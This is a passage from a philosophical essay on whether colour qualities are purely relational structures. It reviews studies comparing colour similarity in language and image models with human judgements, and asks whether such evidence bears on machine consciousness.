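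Lyre takes the idea from Russell's April 1928 letter to Newman. Russell wrote that he had not really intended to say that we know only the structure of the physical world, since he had always assumed that the things we perceive and those we don't are continuous in space and time. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the letter, so historians may have misread Russell's reaction. Lyre's argument does not depend on what Russell meant.

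It explains well how the brain's activity can be about anything in particular, but it is less helpful for explaining what makes a quality red. The relation between orange and red is not a distance in space or an interval of time. Suppose the brain's states for four hues formed a rectangle on the cortex, 3 millimetres by 4. The wooden pegs from the first section form a rectangle of the same shape, and their relations are also spatial, but a board of pegs doesn't experience colour.

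Lyre wouldn't say that it does, since the board lacks the mechanism that he thinks makes brain states conscious. As a physicalist, he also holds that the relations among brain states account for all their effects, and he denies that his view is a form of realism about experience. He can therefore rely on the physical nature of neurons without contradicting himself, but he gives up the idea that a pattern would be enough wherever it occurred.

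He still has to explain why a certain arrangement of brain states amounts to similarity in colour and not in pitch. Merely adding that light causes the states in one arrangement and sound causes those in the other won't solve the problem if Newman's objection extends to every version of the causal theory of perception, as *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues. That theory holds that we perceive a thing partly because it causes us to have an experience.

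### Telling stimuli apart

Rosenthal's just noticeable differences connect more specifically to the world. An experimenter can show that a claim about them is false by presenting two lights repeatedly. D is not a relation of this kind, because its values don't depend on what anyone can tell apart.

The physical stimuli make the account informative. Rosenthal's comment on symmetry shows how much depends on them. He says that if a quality space had an axis of symmetry, it would represent the matching qualities on either side as identical. The square of red, yellow, green and blue has such an axis through yellow and blue. Red and green occupy matching corners, so they would be one quality. But people can tell red lights from green ones, so by Rosenthal's own premise the qualities must differ.

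He can avoid the contradiction by considering which stimulus goes with each corner. One corner corresponds to light of about 650 nanometres and the other to light of about 520 nanometres, so they represent different qualities. But then the wavelengths, rather than the pattern, distinguish red from green.

One version of Newman's objection uses a device of Frank Ramsey's. In a theory about both observable and unobservable things, every term for something unobservable is replaced with "some property" or "some relation". Kleiner reports a theorem that the resulting sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model that fits the observations and contains the right number of unobservable things. So the sentence can be highly informative about what we observe, but the only information it gives about the rest is how many things there are.

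We can observe which lights a person can tell apart, but not the qualities that the lights produce in her. If we map the lights she can tell apart and add only that she has some set of qualities with some relation of the same form, the addition tells us only how many qualities there are. Rosenthal avoids this problem by also claiming that stimuli cause the qualities and that the qualities enable her to discriminate the stimuli. But light also causes signals in the optic nerve, and she couldn't tell lights apart without those signals. He therefore needs a further reason to place the qualities in later mental states rather than in the optic nerve, and the map of discriminations doesn't give him one.

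Rosenthal can accept all this, since he derives the relations among qualities from those among stimuli. His account is relational, but the things it relates include lights, sounds and odours, which have physical natures of their own.

### Structure inside each quality

Integrated information theory (IIT) instead holds that each quality has an internal structure. Hendren and colleagues argue that this gives similarity research a principled answer to Newman's objection. If red and orange are alike because of their internal structures, the similarities people report are no longer arbitrary.

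IIT gives a procedure for calculating a structure from a description of a physical system in a particular state. The structure consists of the causes and effects that the system's parts specify, alone and in combination, and the overlaps among these causes and effects. According to the theory, every feature of an experience corresponds to a feature of this structure. For colour, Hendren and colleagues suggest that small groups of densely connected neurons would yield structures they call kernels, one for the way each colour feels.

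Nobody has yet worked out what a colour kernel is like. Hendren and colleagues call the idea "just a placeholder for now", because introspection can't divide red into parts and calculating the structures from real neurons is very demanding. They propose to work backwards from people's similarity judgements. Researchers would calculate kernels for several hues and look for a feature that makes the kernels for red and orange more alike than those for red and blue. There may be many ways to compare two complicated structures, and the judgements would help researchers find the right one. But if researchers choose the comparison because it reproduces the judgements, the match is weak evidence that the kernels explain them. They would need to test the comparison on colours they had not used to choose it.

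An internal structure is still a structure, so Newman's argument applies to it too. Kleiner considers IIT a perfect example of the problem. The theory produces a mathematical object and states that an experience has the same form, but does not explain how to interpret that object in terms of experience. If all we know about the experience is that it has enough elements, we can always define relations on them that give it the required form.

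This matters less for experiences of space than for experiences of red. Someone looking at a wall can notice that one region of her visual field includes another and that two regions overlap. We can check whether the relations in the calculated structure correspond to these, so Hendren and colleagues have a reasonable answer for space. An experience of red has no noticeable parts, so we can't say which relations among parts the theory is meant to match. The physical relations are not arbitrary, since IIT takes them to be causal, but that doesn't explain why this causal structure should be red.

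Even if this reply succeeds, it doesn't save the purely relational view. Lyre calls IIT the opposite of structuralism because it makes qualities intrinsic. He overlooks the possibility of an intrinsic nature that is wholly structural, but he is right that on IIT red's relations to other qualities result from what red already is and do not constitute it.

### Relations with nothing beneath them

A purely relational account of colour would still face the objection that it leaves something out, even if everyone agreed on which relation holds among colours. On this account, red is whatever stands in certain relations to orange and green, orange is whatever stands in certain relations to red and green, and so on, so no colour seems to have a nature of its own.

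Ontic structuralists reply that the demand for something beneath the relations is mistaken, because it assumes that a thing must have a nature before it can be related to other things. Many philosophers of physics reject this assumption. On the moderate version of ontic structuralism, which Lyre says is the most widely held, both relations and the things that stand in them exist, but there is nothing more to the things than their relations. The charge that the related things are absent is therefore false on this version.

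Quantum physics provides an example of what such things might be like. In *On Kinds of Indiscernibility in Logic and Metaphysics*, Caulton and Butterfield (2011) discuss Simon Saunders's argument about two particles, such as electrons, in the singlet state. Any measurement on one particle has the same outcome probabilities as it would on the other, so no such measurement distinguishes them. But each has the opposite spin to the other, and nothing has the opposite spin to itself, so there must be two particles. Caulton and Butterfield say that on such a view things can be distinct without being individuals, since nothing true of one is false of the other.

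The same reasoning applies to the square of colours. Red and green have the same pattern of distances, but they are about 5.7 units apart, and no quality is 5.7 units from itself. So red and green are two qualities, and Rosenthal was wrong to infer that qualities in symmetrical positions would be identical.

Critics can object that this gets the explanation backwards, since perhaps two particles can have opposite spins only because there are already two of them. Caulton and Butterfield point out that anyone can agree that things are distinct if a relation distinguishes them in this way, but that reducing identity to such facts is controversial. The argument from spin may therefore show that there are two particles without explaining what makes them two. The structuralist can answer that neither the particles nor the relation comes first. This seems coherent, and the same is plausibly true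 of the places in the series of whole numbers and the relations between them.

The answer is harder to extend from particles to qualities. A physicist need not say which of the two particles is which, but seeing red obviously differs from seeing green. An account on which the square contains two distinct qualities, but nothing determines which is red, leaves out what it was supposed to explain. For colours, the structuralist needs a structure that determines which quality is which, as well as that they are distinct, and such a structure must be asymmetrical.

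Another difference is that the two particles exist together, whereas someone can see red when nobody is experiencing green. The structuralist can reply that the relations hold among types of quality, which are positions that brain states occupy. This explains how red can be related to green when nobody is experiencing green, but it brings in something besides the relations, because brain states have physical properties of their own.

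A diagram of colour space has the same structure as someone's colour qualities, but it is not an experience. An ontic structuralist can explain this by saying that real relations hold among the qualities, and that the diagram only represents them. But their pattern can't be what makes these relations real, because the diagram has the same pattern. The structuralist therefore has to say what the relations are, as well as what they relate.

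### Relational but not purely structural

Different relations can have the same pattern. For example, "older than" and "heavier than" may put three people in the same order. A relationalist can therefore deny that colours have natures of their own while accepting that the relation between them has one.

This suggests two versions of the purely relational view. The strict version says that a quality is fixed by the pattern alone, whatever the relation is. Newman's argument refutes this version, because the version implies that a spoon could be the quality red. The looser version says that a quality is fixed by its place under one particular relation, such as experienced similarity. The replies to Newman can be compared by what they add to the pattern and whether they are compatible with the looser version.

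| Reply | What it adds to the pattern | Do relations among qualities still fix each quality? |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenal structuralism, as Chalmers describes it | Experienced similarity along natural dimensions | Yes |
| Kleiner | Experienced relations that change along with the mathematical ones | The definition leaves this open |
| Lyre | Space, time and the physical brain | Yes, for states that the brain makes conscious |
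| Rosenthal | Physical stimuli and their effects on perceivers | No, relations to stimuli are needed as well |
| IIT | A causal structure inside each quality | No |

The looser version is informative, and relational in a clear sense. Its opponents will object that if experienced similarity can have a nature that no pattern captures, it is hard to see why red can't have one too. The relationalist can reply that needing fewer unexplained natures is an advantage. People can distinguish millions of colours, and instead of a separate nature for each, the looser version would need only the nature of one relation, or of a few. But someone who thinks that colours are mixtures of a few basic qualities can claim much the same advantage.

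Mary's case is a more serious problem for the looser version. She has seen many shades of grey in her black-and-white room, and some look more alike to her than others, so she is already acquainted with experienced similarity. If red is only a place in a structure of experienced similarities, she could learn from books everything there is to know about what red is. Chalmers thinks she still wouldn't know what it is like to see a rose, even if someone told her that the numbers in the books stand for positions along dimensions of experience.

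A relationalist could deny that Mary is missing any fact. This is close to Carnap's position as Chalmers presents it, since Carnap would probably have dismissed the question of what she learns as meaningless. Clark's suggestion that she gains only a new way of recognising red would also support this denial.

The relationalist could say instead that Mary knows only similarity in lightness, and that colours are also related by similarity in hue, which she has never experienced. That would explain her ignorance without giving red a nature of its own. But similarity in hue would then have a nature that people can grasp only by seeing colours. The relationalist would agree with defenders of the intrinsic view that structure leaves out something about colour experience, and would disagree only about whether that something belongs to each colour separately or to the relation between them.

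## Colour similarity measured in language models

Researchers can compare a machine's table of colour similarities with a human one, as they do with tables made from brain activity. This gives them structural evidence about the machine, meaning evidence about how similar its internal states or outputs are to one another.

A language model is a network trained to predict words in text. It turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and modifies these vectors through a series of layers. The last layer produces a probability for each possible word. An experimenter can measure colour similarity in the model's answers, by asking it how different red and orange are, or in its internal states, by calculating how close the vectors for "red" and "orange" are at some layer.

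Measuring colour similarity from a model's answers and from its internal vectors can give different results. A model might use a formula for colour differences to reach its answers, even if its vector for red is no closer to the one for orange than to the one for green. Its vectors could also have the pattern of human colour similarities without affecting its answers. Anyone who can use a model can record its answers, but measuring its vectors requires access to the network itself.

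### Colour words in text-trained models

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues studied BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three models trained only on text. They compared the models' internal vectors for 18 common colour words with the words' positions in CIELAB, a standard colour space with axes for lightness, red–green and blue–yellow. Distances in CIELAB approximate the differences people perceive. To place each word in this space, the researchers averaged the positions of the coloured chips that people had called by that name.

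They first compared the two tables of similarities using rank correlation, which is 1 if both put all the pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. With the words in matching sentences, the best layers scored 0.24 for BERT and 0.23 for ELECTRA. These correlations are weak but unlikely to be due to chance, and they disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours.

A second test gave a much stronger result. The researchers fitted a linear map from the vectors to the CIELAB coordinates, and it explained about three quarters of the variation in colour, even after they subtracted what a map to shuffled coordinates could explain. The two results are compatible because a word's vector also carries information about grammar and usage. That information affects the overall distances between vectors, but a linear map can pick out the few dimensions that carry colour.

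### Ratings in six modalities

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli described in text, and averaged ten ratings for each pair. The colours were 14 hues given as hex codes, which are six-character codes for the amounts of red, green and blue light. Each prompt also included three human ratings as examples.

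The highest correlations between the language models' similarity ratings and human data were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness, 0.89 for colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre. Multidimensional scaling of GPT-4's colour ratings produced the colour wheel. In the pitch ratings, tones an octave apart were rated as especially similar, as they are by Western listeners.

Like the brain studies that Kob describes, these comparisons rely on labelled tables. The correlation can also be high when the broad groups are right, with reds far from blues, but the relations within each group are wrong.

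### Matching colours without labels

In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) tried to match colours across sets of similarity ratings using only the rated differences, without colour labels. 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red–green colour blindness rated the difference between pairs drawn from 93 colours on a scale from 0 to 7. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated every pair five times from hex codes, without any human ratings in the prompt.

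For example, suppose a person's ratings and a model's ratings both exactly match the distances in the lopsided shape from the section on inversion, but someone has removed the colour names from the model's table.

1. Choose a way of matching the person's four hues with the model's four unnamed items.
2. For each of the six pairs of hues, take the difference between the person's distance and the model's distance for the matching pair, and square it.
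3. Add up the six squares. The correct matching gives 0. Swapping red and green gives 4, because four of the distances are now wrong by 1 unit each.
4. Try the other matchings and keep the one with the lowest total.
5. Put the names back and count how many hues match themselves. This percentage is the matching rate.

Four hues have only 24 possible matchings, but 93 colours have about 10¹⁴⁴, far too many to try. Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport makes the search manageable by allowing partial matches. A weight Γ(i, k) represents how strongly colour i in one table goes with colour k in the other. If D and D′ are the distances in the two tables, the algorithm looks for weights that minimise the sum, over all i, j, k and l, of

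(D(i, j) − D′(k, l))² × Γ(i, k) × Γ(j, l).

A difference between two distances adds more to the sum when the weights pair them strongly. The algorithm improves an initial guess step by step, so it can stop at a solution that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. Kawakita and colleagues ran it 500 times from random starting points and kept the solution with the lowest sum. A colour counts as matched if its largest weight goes to the same colour in the other table.

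The results below compare each table with the one from people with typical colour vision. RGB distances come directly from the amounts of red, green and blue light. Guessing would match about one colour in 93.

| Compared with typical human ratings | Rank correlation, using labels | Colours matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 of 93 (91.4%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 of 93 (11.8%) |
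| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4 of 93 (4.3%) |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5 of 93 (5.4%) |
| People with red–green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7 of 93 (7.5%) |

GPT-4's ratings therefore don't simply reproduce RGB or CIELAB distances, although both can be calculated from the hex codes in its prompts. The matching rate counts only exact matches, so it understates how well GPT-3.5 did. Many of GPT-3.5's colours were matched to similar ones, whereas most of CIELAB's were matched to quite different ones.

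When the researchers showed coloured patches instead of codes to a version of GPT-4, the matching rate was slightly lower. They stress that they measured only answers. They had no access to GPT-4's vectors, so they couldn't say whether its internal states have the same structure.

### Why near-symmetry matters

A matching can fail even when two tables are almost identical. The four automorphisms of the rectangle of hues from the first section give four matchings, each with a total of exactly 0, so we can't tell from the distances which one is correct.

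Slight irregularities don't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a person rates blue and red as 4.2 units apart instead of 4, while a model rates yellow and green as 4.2 units apart, and all their other distances match the rectangle. The correct matching now has a total of 0.08, because two distances are each wrong by 0.2. But swapping red with yellow and blue with green lines up the two irregular sides and gives a total of 0, as does rotating the rectangle by half a turn. Both matchings get every hue wrong, so the matching rate is 0 per cent, although the rank correlation between the correctly labelled tables is about 0.94.

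A low matching rate could therefore mean that two structures are very different, or that they are alike but nearly symmetrical. Near-symmetry might help explain why CIELAB matched so few colours, since a rotation or reflection of the whole space would match colours to quite different ones. Kawakita and colleagues don't test this, but one could by examining all the solutions with low sums, not just the lowest, to see whether they are rotations or reflections of one another.

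A high matching rate is harder to explain away, because GPT-4's ratings can match 85 colours correctly only if they share many of the irregularities that distinguish one colour from another in the human ratings. In that comparison, the solutions with low sums also tended to have high matching rates, so it seems that no very different matching fit about as well as the correct one. But both tables are averages, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4's ratings match those of any particular person.

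### Networks trained on images

Image networks can receive the colours themselves instead of names or codes. Results from these networks have been mixed. *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2023) compared the networks' internal representations of colour with similarity judgements from an online survey, and its main finding was that the two differ.

In 2025, Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared the internal states of 16 networks with human similarity judgements of 93 colours, using both labelled comparison and Gromov–Wasserstein matching. According to *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026), only CLIP models, which learn to match images with their captions, reached fine-grained agreement with people.

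Comparing networks with how people name colours gives a different ranking. In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) compared the internal states of eleven image networks with a model of colour naming fitted to a survey of 2,496 participants. The naming model has 86 overlapping categories, so a colour can be partly red and partly dark red. Two masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images and use no text, had the highest rank correlations with the naming model, at about 0.67. The best of the other networks reached 0.58. After Igali and Shamoi removed the agreement that CIELAB distances could explain, the best scores were 0.47 for a masked autoencoder and 0.28 for any other network.

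They suggest that a network has to retain colour to reconstruct an image, though the networks also differed in size and training data. A simpler explanation may be that the network keeps accurate information about pixels. The naming model calculates its categories from hue, saturation and intensity, which come from RGB values, so such a network might match it without otherwise organising colours as people do. Removing CIELAB distances doesn't fully exclude this, because distances in the two colour spaces differ.

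*Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) tests much smaller differences, like the just noticeable ones from which Rosenthal would build a quality space. For each network, the study takes a given colour, finds the region of colours that the network's internal states barely distinguish from it, and compares that region with the human one. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so identical regions would score 1. The best network scored about 0.22. A network can therefore roughly match the large-scale human arrangement of colours while its thresholds are quite unlike ours.

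These studies don't show whether a network uses the structure they measure, but altering that structure can provide better evidence. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* reports that Pach and colleagues found dimensions resembling hue, saturation and lightness inside the image generator FLUX, and changed the colour of generated objects by altering those dimensions.

### Newer language models

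In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) studied five text-trained models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and one model that also takes images. They entered colour descriptions written by people, such as "dark green", and compared the similarities among the resulting vectors at each layer with the similarities among the colours in CIELAB. The models are open, date from 2023 and 2024, and are much smaller than the leading commercial systems of 2026.

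The alignment on these descriptions was weak, mostly between 0 and 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was highest in the early layers and had fallen by about 80 per cent by the last one. The researchers think the later layers serve to predict words, a task for which perceived similarity matters less.

A model can retain information about colour even when its alignment is weak. A simple classifier using vectors from the sixth layer of Mistral-7B distinguished warm colours from cool ones with 96.7 per cent accuracy. Loyola and colleagues argue that the classifier's accuracy rises and falls with alignment across layers, but only 15 of the 120 correlations they calculated were statistically significant.

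Yue, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth*, tested eight models on their answers about images, including newer commercial models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models often succeeded at coarse judgements about colour balance but did poorly at some fine comparisons of colour differences. This doesn't contradict the GPT-4 result, because the tasks were different and the correct answers came from colour formulas rather than similarity ratings like those Kawakita and colleagues used.

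The main comparisons therefore measured different things:

| Study | What it measured | Human standard | Were labels used to compare the structures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdou and colleagues | Internal states | CIELAB | Yes |
| Marjieh and colleagues | Answers | Similarity data | Yes |
| Kawakita and colleagues | Answers | Similarity ratings | Both with and without |
| Wickramanayaka and Oizumi | Internal states | Similarity judgements | Both with and without |
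| Igali and Shamoi | Internal states | Colour naming | Yes |
| Loyola and colleagues | Internal states | CIELAB | Yes |

### Does text already record the similarities?

A language model might reproduce the similarities people see between colours because its training text already records them. People describe orange as reddish yellow, use "red" and "orange" in similar sentences, and publish tables of similarity ratings. Marjieh and colleagues largely accept this explanation and treat their results as a lower bound on how much information about perception can be extracted from language.

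Marjieh and colleagues tested whether the models had simply memorised the ratings by collecting new human ratings for pitch and consonants, which could not have been in the training data. GPT-4's ratings still correlated with the new ones, at 0.92 for pitch and 0.57 for consonants. When the researchers split the human participants into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated with each other at 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants, so GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed among themselves.

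Memorised ratings can't explain that result, but other writing about sound might. When Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, it mentioned octaves and harmonic relations for pitch, and places in the vocal tract for consonants, all of which textbooks discuss. The explanations may not reveal how the model produced its ratings, but they show that it had relevant information from text.

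Abdou and colleagues tested whether patterns of word use are enough to recover the structure of colour similarity. They represented each colour word by how often other words occur within one, two or three words of it. A linear map from these counts to CIELAB did nearly as well as one from BERT's vectors, scoring 0.70 to 0.72 compared with BERT's 0.76. On the comparison of similarity tables, fastText, a simpler method that gives each word a single fixed vector, scored 0.23, almost the same as BERT in matching sentences. Words that often occur in fixed phrases such as "Red Army" matched CIELAB less well, as one would expect if the structure comes from the way people use colour words.

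The results from Loyola and colleagues support the same conclusion. Descriptions containing a basic colour word, such as "bright red", had three to four times the peak alignment of descriptions without one, such as "dull teal". In a smaller sample of English descriptions, alignment in three of the five text models peaked before the first layer had combined information from different words.

Language also affects how a model divides up the colours. Russian has separate basic words for darker and lighter blue. When Marjieh and colleagues had GPT-4 name the same hex codes in English and in Russian, its answers reflected this difference. The codes alone can't explain why the categories changed with the language.

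Text can't be the whole explanation for every network, however. In *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, networks trained only on images predicted about 80 per cent of the human data in a task where participants pick the odd colour out. Networks trained on both images and text accounted for the rest. Masked autoencoders learn without text too. But digital images also reflect human influence, because they store colour as amounts of red, green and blue light, a format designed for human eyes.

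Adding images to a language model has not clearly improved its colour judgements more than its judgements of pitch or taste. GPT-4 improved on the earlier GPT models by an average of 0.15 for colour and 0.16 for both pitch and taste, which suggests that the gains came from better training on text. A more direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one on ordinary text and the other on text without comparisons between colours. The second model could still learn from which objects people call red and which they call orange.

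## Whether structural evidence about machines tells us about their qualities

GPT-4 rates the similarities between colours much as people do. But if red has an intrinsic nature, it may seem that no such finding could help us learn whether the model has the quality red. The argument goes as follows:

1. A sensory quality has an intrinsic nature, which its relations to other things do not exhaust.
2. Structural evidence about a machine reveals only how its internal states or outputs relate to one another.
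3. The same relations could hold among human qualities, among qualities no human has experienced, or among states with no qualities at all.
4. So structural evidence is irrelevant to which qualities a machine has, and to whether it has any.

Premise 1 is the intrinsic view, and premise 2 follows from what structural evidence is. Premise 3 is controversial if it has to include qualities that no human has experienced, because nobody has specified a clear example. For machines, a simpler case is enough. A spreadsheet of average human colour ratings has exactly the human structure, but hardly anyone thinks it has the quality red.

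The conclusion still doesn't follow. The premises show that structural evidence can't prove which qualities a machine has, but evidence can fall short of proof. A fever is compatible with many illnesses besides malaria, yet it is some evidence of malaria, because people with malaria are more likely to have a fever than people without it. Similarly, a human-like colour structure is irrelevant to whether a machine has human-like qualities only if machines with and without those qualities are equally likely to have that structure.

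On the intrinsic view, red's nature is more than its relations, but the two could still always occur together. According to the argument from resemblance, the natures of red, orange and green guarantee that red is more like orange than like green. If so, anything with human colour qualities must have qualities that resemble one another as ours do.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that before any test we are 10 per cent confident that a certain machine has human-like colour qualities. Suppose also that the test will find a human-like colour structure with probability 0.9 if the machine has such qualities, and with probability 0.6 if it doesn't. All these numbers are invented. If we had 1,000 machines of this kind and the numbers were accurate, we should expect the following results:

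| | Structure matches | Structure doesn't match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human-like qualities** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **No human-like qualities** | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| **Total** | 630 | 370 | 1,000 |

Of the 630 machines that match, 90 (about 14 per cent) have human-like qualities, as do 10 of the 370 that don't match (about 3 per cent). A match should therefore raise our confidence that a machine has human-like qualities from 10 to about 14 per cent, and a mismatch should lower it to about 3. A mismatch changes our confidence more because it is four times as likely without human-like qualities as with them, whereas a match is only one and a half times as likely with them as without. If the probability of a match were 0.9 with or without human-like qualities, neither result would change our confidence, and the irrelevance argument would be right.

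Further tests could add to the evidence. If a test of pitch had the same probabilities as the first test and was independent of it, two matches would raise our confidence to 20 per cent. But if the machine had learned about both colour and pitch from human writing, the first match would already lead us to expect the second, so the second would add very little.

No number of matches can help us tell whether a machine has human qualities or alien ones that relate to one another exactly as human colours do. Suppose that 50 of the 900 machines have such alien qualities. They are as likely to match as the 100 machines with human qualities, so we should expect 45 of the 50 to match, along with 90 of the 100. Human qualities are therefore twice as likely as these alien ones both before and after the test.

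### Where the numbers could come from

On the intrinsic view, each of the three numbers needs justification. The 0.6 is the easiest to replace with a realistic figure, because we can test systems that almost nobody believes have colour qualities. Abdou and colleagues in effect did this when they found that simple counts of neighbouring words predicted colour positions nearly as well as BERT's vectors. A model trained on human text is therefore likely to produce a match whether or not it has qualities. If we replace 0.6 with 0.85, a match raises our confidence only from 10 to about 10.5 per cent. A match in a network that had learned from neither text nor human labels might be better evidence.

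The 0.9 is harder to justify. Even if human qualities must resemble one another as ours do, researchers measure a machine's answers or vectors, which might not depend on its qualities. If the qualities had no connection with those answers or vectors, a match would be just as likely if the machine had no qualities.

The initial 10 per cent can't come from structural evidence of this kind. People believe that others have qualities like their own partly because others have similar bodies and brains, and a language model has neither. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, argues that the direct question of whether AI systems can be conscious is currently intractable, partly because no theory of consciousness is universally accepted. Some philosophers give estimates anyway. Schwitzgebel (2026), in a book of the same title, reports that Chalmers argued in 2023 for about 25 per cent confidence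 in AI consciousness within a decade. That estimate covers consciousness of any kind, and a conscious machine might have no colour qualities, or very different ones.

To do better than guess, defenders of the intrinsic view need a principle that connects qualities with something we can observe in a machine.

### Dancing qualia

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) proposes a principle of organizational invariance, which holds that if a system is conscious, any system with the same functional organization has exactly the same experiences, whatever it is made of. A system's functional organization consists of its components, the states each component can be in, and how those states depend on earlier states and on inputs. The principle requires that the organization be detailed enough to determine all the system's behaviour, and that the two systems be in corresponding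 states.

Chalmers offers the principle as a law of nature, and accepts that we can conceive of a system that breaks it. The principle is therefore compatible with the intrinsic view, since a law could connect red's nature with a certain organization even if red does not consist in that organization. He calls this position a sort of nonreductive functionalism.

His main argument against inverted qualities goes like this:

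1. Suppose that a woman sees red when she looks at an apple, while a silicon copy with the same organization sees blue.
2. Imagine a series of systems between them, in which silicon chips replace a further tenth of her neurons at each step and do exactly the same work. Red and blue are so different that ten unnoticeable changes couldn't lead from one to the other. So at some step, two neighbouring systems have noticeably different experiences.
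3. Start with the first of these two systems. Build a silicon version of the circuit in which they differ, and install it beside the original with a switch between them.
4. Flip the switch while she looks at the apple. Her experience changes, say from red to blue. If we flip it back and forth, the colours "dance" before her eyes.
5. Her organization is the same whichever circuit is in use. She therefore doesn't say that anything has changed, or form any new judgement about it, even though she is paying full attention.
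6. It is very implausible that someone rational and attentive could fail to notice such a change. So we should reject the supposition in step 1.

Chalmers also has a "fading qualia" argument. If a series of cases ended in a silicon copy with no experience at all, a rational person somewhere in the middle would see faint pink and sincerely call it bright red. This argument doesn't exclude inversion, because people partway through an inversion could still experience all the distinctions they report.

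Chalmers offers both arguments as showing what is plausible, not as proofs. He adds that if physical details could change our qualities without changing our organization, our own qualities might be changing now without our noticing, since the molecules in our brains change constantly. But someone who thinks qualities depend on living neurons can reply that ordinary molecular changes leave the neurons alive.

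He also imagines carrying out the experiment, and says it would be hard to seriously dispute his report of an unchanging red as evidence. But he would give the same report if his experience had changed, because his organization would be the same. By the test we applied to fevers, the report would be no evidence either way.

Critics attack the claim that she would have to notice the change. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, considers a case in which the front of the brain receives exactly the same input, and thinks it not at all absurd that introspection would then miss a real difference in experience. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, in *Let's Dance!*, say the argument equivocates. If noticing a change means forming a new judgement about it, the set-up guarantees that she won't notice, so her failure is less surprising than it first seems.

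Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports that Chalmers now considers the fading argument the stronger of the two. Ned Block objects that the person in that argument who mistakes pink for red isn't functioning properly, because his introspection is faulty. Chalmers would answer that this person has the same organization as a healthy person, but Block thinks defining health by organization alone begs the question.

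Mogensen suggests a different way out. If seeing red is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, then as chips replace neurons, it gradually becomes unclear whether the pattern is still one of brain activity. It is then indeterminate whether the person still has the original experience, but definite that he has no other, so he never sees faint pink while believing that he sees red. This reply requires consciousness to have vague boundaries and to depend on such large patterns, and Mogensen accepts that both assumptions are controversial.

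If Chalmers's principle is right, a detailed match in causal organization is excellent evidence of shared qualities. But a match in colour ratings is weak evidence of shared organization, so the principle doesn't apply to a language model just because its ratings match ours. Systems with completely different organizations could agree about all 4,278 pairs of the 93 colours in the study by Kawakita and colleagues, as the spreadsheet shows. And no series of replacements that preserve function leads from a human brain to GPT-4.

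### When function fixes only the structure

Saad (2024), in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, describes a hybrid view on which a system's functional structure fixes only how its experiences relate to one another, and some further factor fixes which qualities stand in those relations. Saad doesn't defend the view, but mentions it because biology could be the further factor that explains why people experience ordinary colours instead of inverted ones.

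If a machine is conscious and processes colours as people do, the hybrid view implies that its colour qualities are structured like ours. The qualities themselves could still differ from ours if the machine's further factor is different. Evidence about how the machine functions would therefore be highly relevant to the structure of its experience, but much less relevant to which qualities it has.

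The machine might also have no experience at all. Saad distinguishes several ways consciousness could depend on biology. The weakest, which he calls the biological requirement, is that the laws of nature allow experience only in things with biological states. A hybrid theorist may accept or reject this requirement. If biology explains only why humans have the particular qualities they do, silicon might play the same role in a machine and produce different qualities.

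Experiments on people can't easily distinguish between these possibilities. Suppose scientists found a neural state that occurred exactly when people saw red. Saad points out that seeing red could correlate just as perfectly with whatever function that state performs. A machine without neurons might then have the quality by performing the same function. It might even be conscious because of silicon states that no human can have.

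The hybrid view conflicts with the dancing qualia argument. If function fixes the structure and biology fixes the qualities, switching to a silicon circuit could change a person's qualities without changing any of the similarities among them. She would have no basis for reporting a change. Dennett's coffee tasters make it plausible that a quality could drift unnoticed over several years, but it is harder to believe that someone watching for a sudden change in colour could miss it. Hybrid theorists have to accept that she could miss it, or deny that the silicon circuit could perform the same function as the neurons.

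### Quiddities in silicon

Russellian monists have no obvious reason to think that silicon lacks suitable quiddities. Silicon atoms contain the same kinds of particles as carbon atoms, so if each physical property has the same quiddity everywhere, chips and brains have the same basic ingredients.

Whether a machine has experience depends on how its quiddities combine. Saad thinks that the palette and combination problems put pressure on Russellian theorists to add some other factor. One candidate comes from global workspace theory, which holds that a representation becomes conscious when a central workspace broadcasts it to many other parts of the system. If a workspace made of any material is enough, a machine could have one. But if quiddities combine into experience only in a workspace made of neurons, as one version of the theory might suggest, then silicon chips have the right quiddities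 but no experience.

Russellian monists also have a reason to distrust similarities between a language model's vectors. On Coleman's view, for example, red and orange are alike because they are mixtures of similar ingredients, so the relevant similarities are between physical states. Computers store numbers in a code that needn't preserve closeness. In ordinary eight-digit binary, 127 (01111111) and 128 (10000000) differ in every digit, while 0 and 128 differ in only one. Two vectors can therefore be close together while the electrical states that store them are quite different. These theorists would get better evidence from measuring the chips.

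### Qualities and algorithms

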